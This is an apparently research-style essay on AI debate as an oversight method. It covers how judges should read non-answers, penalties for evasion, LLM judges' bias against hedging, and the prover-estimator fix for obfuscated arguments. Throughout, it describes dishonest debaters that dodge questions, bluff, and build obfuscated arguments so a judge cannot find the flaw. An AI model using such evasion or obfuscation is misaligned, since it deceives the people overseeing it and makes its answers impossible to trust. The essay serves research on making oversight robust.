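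*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) reports an experiment in which senders revealed more bad news when they had information about two attributes instead of one, but receivers didn't become more suspicious about whatever was still missing. A debate judge might similarly be satisfied by a debater that admits one weakness and says nothing about another.

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which senders chose what to show from a larger pool of verifiable evidence. The results matched the main qualitative predictions of their theory. Cao and Sun interpret both this experiment and Jin and colleagues' as evidence that receivers only partly correct for what senders leave out.

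Selection is harder to spot than silence because the debater does show something. If a debater finds ten quotations, each equally likely to have any quality between 0 and 1, and shows only the best, the quality of that quotation will average 0.91. The judge will see no sign that the other nine were left out, and would need to know how many quotations the debater had to choose from in order to allow for them.

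Feedback seems the most practical remedy in these results. Before judging real debates, human judges could practise on debates with known answers and learn after each one whether the silent debater was right. The practice debates would need a realistic share of innocent non-answers, or judges would learn to be too suspicious.

### How AI models read silence

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested how AI models react to missing information in a game called MixTalk. One model, the sender, knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It chooses which facts to state and may lie about them. Another model, the receiver, can check a few of the claims and then must estimate every fact, including those the sender left out. Five models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking, played both roles.

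The researchers measured how far receivers' estimates of omitted facts fell below the average they should have expected before reading the message. They weighted each fact by its importance, with the weights adding up to one. This "pessimism" score ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 in the games with 12 facts. In the games with 24, it was between −0.02 and 0 for Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-4.1-mini. Senders left out facts carrying at least half of the total weight when these three models were the receivers, so the models barely marked senders down for large omissions.

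The receivers weren't necessarily too trusting. A sender had to pay to state a fact, so it might leave out good news to save money, and for some facts it wanted the receiver's estimate to be accurate. The pessimism score can't show whether the receivers were too trusting, because it doesn't compare their estimates with the true values of the omitted facts alone.

Silence sometimes counted against a sender. Gemini 3 Flash left out more than most other senders, and Mahmud and colleagues report that this made receivers more pessimistic and the model less persuasive. They also ran a version in which receivers could see the true value of any fact the sender mentioned. The sender almost stopped inventing facts but left more out, so how a judge interprets silence can matter more when checking improves.

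Mahmud and colleagues also illustrate how a suspicious receiver can draw the wrong conclusion. A sender describes a medical insurance claim but leaves out the patient's risk factors. The receiver assumes the worst about them, infers that the patient's complaints are severe, and so assesses the claim too favourably. A debate judge should therefore work out which answer the missing detail would have supported before deciding which way to shift its belief.

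A model judging a debate may also fail to notice that a question went unanswered. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify information missing from a document. They did poorly, and did worse when less was missing, but improved substantially when a marker showed each omission. A debate transcript could mark omissions too, by recording "no answer given" beside each unanswered question.

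A model that notices a silence may still misread it. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (2026) tested models on wordless replies. Their average accuracy was 0.67 for movements, 0.51 for facial expressions and 0.45 for silence, compared with 0.93 for humans. The tests asked what a person meant to communicate, whereas a debater may fall silent to avoid communicating anything. They also included older models such as GPT-4o, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

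A rule-writer could measure the two rates and tell the judge to apply Bayes' rule, instead of leaving the inference to the model. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tested whether models can follow such instructions. They divided transcripts of historical London criminal trials into pieces of evidence, showed these to models over three rounds, and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Large models roughly followed Bayes' rule even without instructions, and could follow other rules when told to. Small models such as Llama 3.1 8B struggled, though training reduced their errors. The models eventually saw all the evidence, so the experiment tested how they combine evidence but not how they interpret missing evidence.

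Grether's α-β model can measure how much a judge underreacts or overreacts to evidence. It raises the starting odds to the power α and the likelihood ratio to the power β. Bayes' rule sets both to 1, so a judge who starts from even odds and sees a likelihood ratio of 3 should reach 75%. If β is 0.5, the ratio acts like √3, or about 1.7, and the judge reaches only 63%. If β is 2, the ratio acts like 9 and the judge reaches 90%. A rule-writer could estimate β from practice debates and correct the judge's instructions before using its verdicts.

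### The circularity in the judge's update

A measured likelihood ratio describes debaters who faced a particular judge, and they might behave differently if they expected the judge to draw different inferences. Barnes and colleagues recognised this problem in their 2019 debates, though with objections rather than unanswered questions. A debater could challenge an objection to its argument, or concede it and add it to the argument. What the judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters choose to concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer.

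When a debate ended with no objections in dispute, the researchers told the judge to assume it would probably have accepted any objection a debater had conceded. They were fairly sure this assumption was wrong. A dishonest debater with only a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of succeeding, so many of its objections may be bad. The honest debater should challenge an objection only if doing so gives it a better chance of winning than conceding would.

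Suppose the honest debater would win a round about the objection 80% of the time, but would win the debate 85% of the time if it conceded. It should concede, even though the objection is probably wrong. If the judge treats concessions as damaging, the honest debater's chance after conceding might fall to 60%, and it would challenge the objection instead. The remaining concessions would come mostly from debaters who expected to lose that round, so the judge's adopting the harsher interpretation would make it more accurate.

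The same can happen with unanswered questions. If the judge ignores non-answers, honest debaters may skip questions to save space for better arguments, and a non-answer will be weak evidence. If the judge counts non-answers heavily, honest debaters will answer whenever they can, and the remaining non-answers may be stronger evidence. But wrong debaters will also change their behaviour, for example by bluffing, so the ratio could move either way.

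The judge's estimate for silent debaters depends on who stays silent, which in turn depends on the estimate, but this circular problem can still have a solution. In the disclosure example where half of debaters have evidence, suppose the judge starts by treating silence as 0.5. Debaters with evidence below 0.5 stay silent, and the true average for silent debaters is 0.417. If the judge adopts that estimate, debaters with evidence between 0.417 and 0.5 begin to speak, and the average falls to 0.414. Further rounds barely change it. The judge's estimate now agrees with the average for silent debaters, which is why the threshold calculation set the two equal.

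Barnes and colleagues suspected that debate with cross-examination has no stable solution, because a dishonest debater does better when its answers are unpredictable to its opponent but consistent across its own copies. These goals conflict when the opponent is also a copy. If so, training could keep changing how often debaters refuse to answer, and no single likelihood ratio would stay correct.

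## Choosing the consequence of a non-answer

A non-answer can have consequences besides changing the judge's belief. The mildest is that the judge declines to give a confident verdict. A stricter judge might trust the debater's claim less, bar the debater from using it again, or treat the opponent's point as conceded. The harshest consequence is losing the whole debate. Harsher consequences give debaters a stronger reason to answer, but they do more damage when the debater who didn't answer was right.

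### Withholding a confident verdict

Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, wants judges to favour an answer strongly only when they have fully satisfactory reasons to believe it. Even if one debater has been clearer, more cooperative and better at responding to its opponent, the judge should be willing to leave the probability at 50-50 when that debater hasn't answered all of the judge's questions.

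Under this approach, many debates may end without a result, but confident verdicts should be right. An honest debater who misses a question doesn't lose, because the judge never concludes that the debater's answer is wrong. The judge also doesn't rely on the opponent to notice every gap, which matters if both debaters overlook the same thing.

The drawback is that a winning case has to be close to a proof. Bowman acknowledges that debates could become very long, and that the method fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer to a question is too complex for a human judge. Irving and colleagues' original design was meant to handle some such questions by counting an opponent's failure to refute an argument as evidence for that argument.

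Judges may also be overconfident. In the story debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges who were at least 95% sure of their answer were right only 88% of the time.

A 50-50 verdict can also reward evasion. In the story debates, each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for its answer. Suppose the honest debater needs a reply from its opponent to complete its case, and the judge would give the opponent's answer 10% after a reply but 50% after a dodge. The opponent would score about −3.3 by replying and −1 by dodging, so it does better to dodge. A 50-50 verdict therefore makes more sense when the debate is meant to settle a question than when it is meant to train debaters to reply.

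### Discounting one claim

A judge can instead lower its belief in the particular claim that the debater failed to support. Suppose a debater says the water rises because "the iceberg's displacement increases", but won't say whether the displacement includes the air. The judge should trust the claim about displacement less, but give the same weight as before to any separate argument the debater has made that the water rises.

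The effect of a non-answer on the verdict depends on whether the debater's case needs all of its claims or only one. Suppose a debater makes two independent claims, each with a 60% chance of being true, and the judge lowers one to 30% after a non-answer. If either claim is enough to prove the debater's answer, the chance that at least one is true falls from 84% to 72%. If the answer needs both, the chance that both are true falls from 36% to 18%.

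Exposing a flaw in one piece of evidence shouldn't defeat an argument that combines several weak pieces, so Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. Similarly, if a debater can't fully support a claim but had stated only 60% confidence in it, a judge could apply a smaller discount.

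Discounting a claim when a debater won't answer questions about it has little effect on the debater's reward if the claim barely affects the verdict. That is reasonable for minor points, but a debater could dodge many questions that each seem minor. The judge also has to understand which conclusions depend on the claim. A judge who doesn't understand floating might lower its belief in "displacement increases" and still accept "so the water spills over".

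### Preclusion

Preclusion bars a debater from later relying on a claim it would not commit to. As Barnes and colleagues describe it, if a debater dismisses claim C as wrongly framed but later uses C, its opponent can show the judge the earlier reply.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater might ask, "Counting both ice and air, does the iceberg's displacement increase?" If the opponent won't commit to an answer, it can't later argue that the water spills over because displacement increases. The opponent's argument then goes straight from "the iceberg sinks lower" to "the water spills over", and the judge can see that a step is missing.

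Preclusion removes the main benefit of this kind of evasion, the chance to choose a convenient meaning later. An honest debater loses only the use of one claim, and the rule can reduce even that loss by allowing the claim again if the debater commits to it while its opponent still has time to respond.

Courts have a similar reason for excluding some evidence. Under one American rule, a party who wants to prove what a document says must normally produce the original. Nance (1991) explains in *Missing Evidence* that the rule is meant to give the party a reason to bring the original, which is better than a copy. It doesn't imply that a court is better off with no evidence than with a copy, and courts make exceptions when the party can't reasonably produce the original. A debate judge could likewise ignore a paraphrase until the debater supplies the quotation, unless the debater has a good reason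 for not having it.

A party may also prefer preclusion to an adverse inference. In a US antitrust case involving missing text messages, the company Vyera proposed that it be barred from calling a former employee to testify or using documents he had written. The court adopted that proposal instead of drawing an adverse inference against Vyera.

In debate, preclusion can be hard to enforce because a debater can reword the barred claim. "The iceberg pushes aside more water" means much the same as "the iceberg's displacement increases", but a program that searches for repeated phrases would miss the match. The judge has to decide whether the two claims are the same, and a judge who doesn't know the subject may get this wrong.

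A debater who only attacks its opponent's case may not need C. It might refuse to say whether uneven density matters, then attack whichever position its opponent takes. The rule should bar it from arguing either that C is true or that C is false until it commits to an answer. Preclusion will sometimes exclude a true claim and make the verdict less accurate. A developer may accept this in training if debaters learn to commit, but has less reason to when somebody needs the answer now.

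### Treating the point as conceded

A judge could also treat an unanswered point as conceded, as judges often do in competitive debate, and the debater loses it by default. The opponent then does not have to prove the point, so a debater without room to answer everything can lose points it was right about.

In July 2020, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski and Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, discussed this problem online. Demski began with a judge who votes for the answer that seems more likely. Such a judge gives debaters little reason to improve arguments that don't change the result. Early in training, when both debaters argue badly, catching one in a lie is only weak evidence that the other is right. Late in training, the debater who answers first will usually have chosen the right answer. The judge may learn to trust that debater, who then has no need to support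 its claims.

Demski also rejected the rule that a claim is true if nobody opposes it and false if somebody refutes it, unless somebody refutes the refutation. This rule rewards whoever speaks last. Under another rule, the first debater caught in a falsehood loses, and if neither is caught, the judge votes for the more likely answer. Demski initially liked this rule, but realised that a debater could avoid being caught by giving no details.

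Demski illustrated this with a debate about the sum of a list of numbers, in which the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The first debater says the sum is 92. The second says it is 91, with the first half of the list adding up to 50 and the second half to 41. The first debater calls this a lie but won't say which half is wrong, because any detail would give its opponent something to attack. The first debater wins because the judge expects it to be honest.

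Christiano proposed that the judge's conclusion depend on how much of the debate remains. If nobody challenges a statement, the judge should assume that its author could have defended it in the time left. If no time is left, the judge should infer nothing from the lack of a challenge. When a debater challenges a statement, the rest of the debate is about it.

To compare these rules, suppose the list is 15, 12, 9, 14, 10, 6, 20 and 5. The second debater is right that it adds up to 91.

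- **Voting for the likelier answer:** The judge can't add either half of the list, so it falls back on its trust in the first debater and chooses 92.
- **Treating unanswered claims as true:** The first debater's accusation stands unless the second debater replies, and that reply stands unless the first debater answers it. The result depends on who speaks last.
- **Christiano's rule:** If the first debater challenges neither half, the judge assumes that the second debater could have defended 50 and 41. The judge adds them and chooses 91.

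Under Christiano's rule, the first debater could instead say that the first half adds up to 51. The debate would then be about those four numbers. The second debater would divide them into pairs adding up to 27 and 23, and the first would have to dispute one of those sums. If it says that 15 and 12 make 28, the judge can add them and see that the claim is wrong.

This takes two challenges, so the debate must last long enough for both. A list of 1,024 numbers would need nine challenges to reach a single pair. If the debate is too short for all the necessary challenges, the judge should be less certain about a statement that nobody challenged.

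Demski objected to telling debaters how long the debate will last, because they could make indefensible claims at the end. He suggested ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every round, so that a debater could never be sure a claim would go unchallenged. But if the chance of another round were always 80%, the debate would have only a 13% chance of lasting nine more rounds, so it would rarely settle the sum of 1,024 numbers.

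Christiano said it was still an open research question how much a judge can infer from an unchallenged statement. Early in training, debaters aren't yet good at defending claims, so a judge would be wrong to assume that the debater who made the statement could have defended it. Even later, the lack of a challenge shows only that neither debater expected to gain much from one.

Demski remained sceptical that debaters would break their arguments into pieces the judge could check, since they could use circular arguments or very long chains of claims. Christiano replied that the judge would be very uncertain about the last claim in such a chain, and that this uncertainty should carry back to the main conclusion. The judge would then give a verdict without much confidence, which is the mild consequence Bowman recommends.

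A rule for non-answers can use Christiano's idea without treating every unanswered point as conceded. It should apply only when the opponent has made a specific claim that the debater could challenge and enough of the debate remains to test it. A bare accusation such as "you're lying" is not specific enough, and a new objection in the last turn comes too late to be tested.

### Losing the whole debate

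Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish exposed misleading behaviour, even if that meant not getting an answer. Barnes and colleagues went further in the 2019 debates by telling the judge to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so a debater caught lying or misleading should lose. Finding one clear lie can be much easier than comparing two complicated arguments.

This rule could work even though real debaters aren't always honest. If complete honesty beats every dishonest strategy, a debater trained to play as well as possible should become honest. But Barnes and colleagues recognised that training might not achieve this. If a debater loses for telling even one lie, it gains nothing by cutting its lies from ten to two, so it may never discover that honesty wins.

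Michael and colleagues decided against automatic loss because honest debaters make mistakes and judges couldn't always tell whether a debater had lied. They also wanted to see which norms would develop without such a rule.

A norm against lying developed anyway. Judges usually ruled strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer, because the honest debater had made a mistake or the dishonest one had persuaded the judge that its opponent had lied. At least once, the honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, or about two debates, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it.

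The case for automatic loss therefore depends on how skilled the debaters are. Michael and colleagues expect penalties for exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve, because strong debaters should make fewer innocent mistakes. Their evidence comes from human debaters in 2023, so a developer would need to check how often current AI debaters make such mistakes.

Automatic loss is harder to justify for a non-answer than for a lie, because a non-answer doesn't show that the debater said anything false. If wrong debaters fail to answer 60% of the time and right ones 50%, then when only one debater fails to answer, that debater is wrong in just 60% of cases. Judges in the story debates were right 84% of the time overall. If a judge would be about that accurate in these debates, automatic loss would replace its verdict with a much less accurate one. The instruction to reject any solution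 that cited an advanced theorem without proof carried a similar risk.

In some formats, even a small consequence can decide the whole debate. Under the 2019 rules, whoever won the last round, which concerned one narrow claim, won the debate. A debater that lost that claim because it didn't answer a question therefore lost the whole debate. Christiano told Demski that the team had since changed this. Debaters now returned to the original question after settling the smaller dispute, and a debater who had made an untenable claim received a separate penalty.

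### Separating the penalty from the verdict

Courts have long used adverse inferences both as evidence and as punishment. Adams (2011), in *Spoliation of Electronic Evidence*, compares two American cases in which judges imposed such inferences as sanctions for destroying evidence. In one, the jury instruction included a presumption that the evidence was relevant and would have helped the innocent parties. In the other, the judge based the sanction on signs of intentional destruction and framed the instruction as an inference instead of a presumption.

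Nance (2010), in *Adverse Inference About Adverse Inferences*, argues that courts should sharply reduce their use of adverse inferences when a party tampers with evidence. The inferences are ambiguous and can prejudice jurors. More importantly, they involve the jury in controlling how parties preserve and select evidence before trial, which is the judge's job. The judge can instead bar a party from contesting an issue or order it to pay money. Nance (2011), in *Evidentiary Foul Play*, adds two more sanctions, dismissing the case and entering a default judgment. Of these sanctions, only a payment does not affect the outcome of the case.

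Adams takes the opposite view, and would leave most cases of lost electronic evidence to the lawyers' arguments rather than to sanctions. In AI debate, each approach suits a different purpose. If the debate only has to settle a question, the opponent can point out the non-answer and the judge can decide what it shows. A separate penalty would achieve nothing in that case, because nobody is training the debaters. In training, the developer also wants to change how debaters behave, and can do that through the reward without changing the verdict.

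A developer could have a judge decide the question and a separate referee decide whether a debater evaded. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* suggests a related division, in which a mediator screens out arguments that break the rules before the judge sees them. A referee for non-answers wouldn't need to hide anything from the judge, because the judge may still use a non-answer as evidence.

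For example, suppose each debater's reward is the judge's probability for its answer minus the probability for its opponent's answer. The judge is 80% sure that the water level stays the same and 20% sure that it rises, so the honest debater receives 0.6 and its opponent −0.6. But the honest debater has refused to explain a word it used, and the developer wants to penalise it by 0.2.

| Method | Verdict for "stays the same" | Honest debater's reward | Opponent's reward |
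|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 80% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Judge lowers the probability | 70% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Referee deducts 0.2 | 80% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Referee transfers 0.2 to the opponent | 80% | 0.4 | −0.4 |

If the judge lowers the probability only to punish the honest debater, anyone who relies on the verdict gets a worse answer. Deducting the penalty from the debater's reward instead avoids this, but the opponent gains nothing by exposing the evasion and may stop asking questions. Transferring the penalty to the opponent restores the incentive to ask and keeps the game zero-sum. It also gives debaters a reason to look for trivial non-answers, so the referee should penalise only refusals that meet the rule's conditions.

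The referee should also consider how much the debater has already lost through the verdict. If the refusal was real evidence and lowered the judge's probability from 80% to 75%, the honest debater's reward has already fallen by 0.1. A further deduction of 0.1 would bring the total loss to 0.2.

Separating the penalty from the verdict also lets a debate's designers follow both Irving and Michael. A debater caught misleading the judge could receive the reward for a complete loss, as Irving and colleagues' approach would suggest, and the judge could still report the answer it thinks is right, as Michael and colleagues asked their judges to do.

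Nance's earlier work helps identify which non-answers deserve a penalty. It distinguishes evidence that neither party found, evidence that both could have presented but neither did, and evidence that one party withheld when the other couldn't reasonably get it. Only the debater can say what they meant by "displacement", so refusing to explain that word is the clearest case for a penalty.

The table applies these consequences to the ice-cube debate and the related iceberg arguments. Unless noted otherwise, the question was clear and the debater had room to reply.

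| Non-answer | Effect on the verdict | Penalty in training |
|---|---|---|
| Asks once what "density varying" means | None until the questioner has clarified it | None |
| Can't say how many millimetres the ice sinks without knowing the bubble's size | None | None |
| Leaves a minor objection unanswered after using the whole turn on a stronger point | None from the silence itself | None |
| Cites "a known buoyancy effect" but won't give the calculation when asked | Trust that claim less | Small, if the debater clearly has the calculation |
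| Won't say whether uneven density changes the water level | Bar it from arguing either way until it commits | Small, if it refuses again after the questioner rewords the question |
| Won't say whether "displacement" includes the air, even after the questioner rewords the question | Ignore the claim that displacement increases, and any conclusion that needs it | Moderate |
| Doesn't challenge a specific, supported objection when enough of the debate remains to test it | Treat the objection as probably right | None beyond the effect of the verdict |
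| Avoids a question by falsely denying that it said displacement increases | Distrust its unsupported claims, but decide the answer on all the evidence | Loss of the whole debate |

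## Protecting the debater who does not know

A penalty for non-answers gives debaters a reason to answer even when they don't know the answer. Suppose an opponent asks whether uneven density changes the final water level, and an honest debater is only 70% sure that it doesn't. The debater can admit its doubt and accept the penalty, or it can say "no" as if it were certain.

### When guessing pays

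Let d be the cost of a non-answer. This includes any formal penalty and whatever the debater loses when the judge draws an adverse inference. Let p be the debater's confidence in its best guess. The guess is wrong with probability 1 − p. The judge or the opponent catches a wrong answer with probability q, and the debater then loses c. Guessing therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p) × q × c, and it pays when

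(1 − p) × q × c < d

which is the same as p > 1 − d ÷ (q × c).

The table shows the confidence above which guessing pays when a wrong answer costs 1 if caught.

| Cost of a non-answer (d) | Half of wrong answers caught | 90% of wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 44% |

If the judge catches half of wrong answers and the penalty for a non-answer is 0.2, a debater who is 70% sure the answer is "no" does better to say "no" than to give a non-answer. If the penalty is 0.5, guessing is better at any confidence above zero.

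These figures leave out what a debater gains when the judge believes its guess. If an unchallenged answer gains 0.2, a non-answer loses 0.2, and the judge catches half of wrong answers, the threshold falls from 60% to 33%.

A rule-writer who wants debaters to guess less can lower d, the penalty for a non-answer, or raise q. Setting d to zero removes the incentive to guess, but it also lets a debater say "I don't know" to everything. Raising q means checking more answers, which isn't always possible. When nobody can check an answer, q is close to zero, and almost any penalty for a non-answer gives the debater a reason to guess. A uniform penalty therefore does the most harm on the questions a judge most needs help with. The alternative is to penalize honest uncertainty less than evasion, which requires a way to tell them apart.

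### Exams that give no credit for "I don't know"

Language models face similar incentives in the tests that developers use to compare them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models state falsehoods confidently partly because these tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit.

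OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model with confidence p can expect p − 3 × (1 − p) points from answering, which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and the SimpleQA results would give gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −51.

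Stating the penalty changes how models answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When a wrong answer lost 1 point but the question didn't mention this, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question. When the question explained the scoring, it averaged 0.18, and the other three models improved too. But when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, even though they were told the penalty. They were too confident and would have done better by never answering. Debaters might also guess too often, even if they are told the penalties.

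*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) proposes a different score, which separates overconfidence in wrong answers from uncertainty that a model expresses by abstaining. The paper applied versions of this score to six models on 12 benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, all six models scored below zero.

Training models to follow a stated target has also been difficult. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), most earlier methods teach a model one fixed attitude to risk, which it can't adapt to different users. An earlier attempt put the target in the prompt, but the model's behaviour didn't change with the target. The paper proposes a new training method to fix this.

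Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a real question. They also note that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves no place for "I would guess". This gap matters in debate, where an honest reply may well fall between a firm answer and "I don't know".

An exam also has an answer key, whereas a debate judge misses some wrong answers. Suppose the judge catches only half of them and gives full credit for the rest. With a penalty of 3 points, guessing then raises a debater's expected score whenever its confidence is above 50%, not 75%. The rule-writer would need a penalty of 7 points to restore the 75% threshold.

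### Judges who mark down hedging

A judge may penalize an honest debater for expressing uncertainty even if the rule does not. Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI judges mark down hedged answers in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* They took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to factual questions, and added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I am confident that" without changing the answers. Five AI models then marked each answer right or wrong. The models could see the correct answer, so the added phrases should have made no difference.

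The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's right answers.

| Judge | Plain answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo was the exception. Sounding confident didn't help either, since most judges accepted slightly fewer right answers when the researchers added confident phrases.

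Lee and colleagues also asked the judges to choose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction, a task closer to judging a debate. When neither response expressed confidence or doubt, Llama 3 8B chose correctly 77.0% of the time and GPT-4o 93.3%. When the right response hedged and the wrong one sounded confident, those figures fell to 52.2% and 90.3%. In a separate comparison, Llama 3 70B preferred a stronger model's responses to a weaker one's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's.

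Human judges hardly reacted to hedging. They graded 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged answers correctly, though only three people judged each version of 100 answers. They could also see the correct answer, which a debate judge can't, so debate judges may behave differently. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites research finding that people who rate models' responses often prefer confident ones, and warns that models trained on those ratings learn to sound confident.

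Later studies suggest that the problem has persisted in AI judges. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models scoring answers to job interview questions gave confident answers an average of 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610. Three methods of reducing the bias helped overall, but some models kept their bias or became more biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several. Newer models may do better, so a rule-writer should test the judge that will be used by adding hedges to some debates, removing them from others, and seeing whether its verdicts change.

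A debater who is 60% sure is wrong more often than one who is 95% sure, so a judge should trust its claim less. But the judge should reduce its trust only as much as the doubt warrants, and a phrase such as "I'm not sure" doesn't show how much that is. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that models don't use such phrases consistently enough for them to indicate how accurate an answer is.

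Asking a debater to state its confidence as a number makes its doubt more precise but not necessarily more accurate. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. A judge therefore needs a record of how often a debater is right at each level of confidence it claims.

### An error that neither debater can find

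An honest debater can be certain an argument is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. Under Christiano's 2020 rule, the judge assumes that a debater could have defended any statement its opponent didn't challenge. This assumption is reasonable if an opponent who knows an argument is wrong can find the mistake. An obfuscated argument is one so large that the opponent can't find the mistake in it.

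Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. The debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a quick test which shows that it does, without revealing the factors, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false. But to say which one, the honest debater would have to know something about the factors, and repeating the process with new values of X would eventually reveal them.

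The honest debater can only reply, "I don't know which claim is wrong, but one of them is." If the judge counts this as a non-answer, the false argument wins. But accepting the reply as a refutation would let the dishonest debater use it against the honest debater's proof.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes in its proof would be easy to find, so the opponent's failure to find one is evidence that the proof is sound. By contrast, factoring a huge number is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. But in less artificial debates, the honest debater may have no way to show the judge this difference.

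A dishonest debater can construct such an argument for a false claim F as follows:

1. It picks a statement A that both debaters think has a 50% chance of being true.
2. It claims that A is true, and that if A is true, then F is true.
3. Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second is false, and if A is false, the first is.
4. It splits each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time.

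After ten rounds of splitting, the argument contains 1,024 claims, one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the whole argument fails, but each claim it examines has a 99.9% chance of being true. A judge who checks ten claims at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument of this kind for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments could be just as long. One about icebergs had about 30 steps when less than half of it had been written out. A judge therefore can't simply reject long arguments, or treat an opponent's failure to find a mistake as an admission that there isn't one.

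### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate that doesn't require the opponent to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, builds the argument, and the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover says whether the original claim is true, and the estimator states the probability that it is.
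2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. If these new probabilities conflict with the estimator's earlier one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If they conflict in the other direction, it loses.
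5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into four smaller ones, and neither debater knows which is false. The estimator can give each a 75% chance of being true while saying that they can't all be true. The prover then has to pick one and show that 75% is badly wrong. The claim it picks is probably true, which makes the estimate wrong by 25 percentage points. If the prover hides the possible mistake among four more claims, the next estimate is wrong by only about 6 points. The prover gains little, because it can't find the mistake either.

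This protects a debater whose honest answer is "something here is wrong, but I can't say what". Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can match a dishonest prover on average without vastly more computing power. But the computing power it needs grows quickly with the number of smaller claims. In their bound, going from two claims per round to four multiplies it by 128.

The estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their steps. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the steps don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. If each positive study has at most a 1% chance of being overturned, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of failing. With the same 1% doubt about each step, an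 argument that needs all ten of its steps could fail up to 10% of the time, and one that needs all thousand of its steps could fail every time.

The debater arguing for a true claim (the prover) loses if every available argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules give no way to distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments. The burden of uncertainty therefore falls on the prover. This is sensible when accepting a false claim would be dangerous, but the judge would sometimes fail to learn something true.

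Their first version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

Training models to debate this way has been hard so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages, and more capable models checked the final claims. They trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). They rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers.

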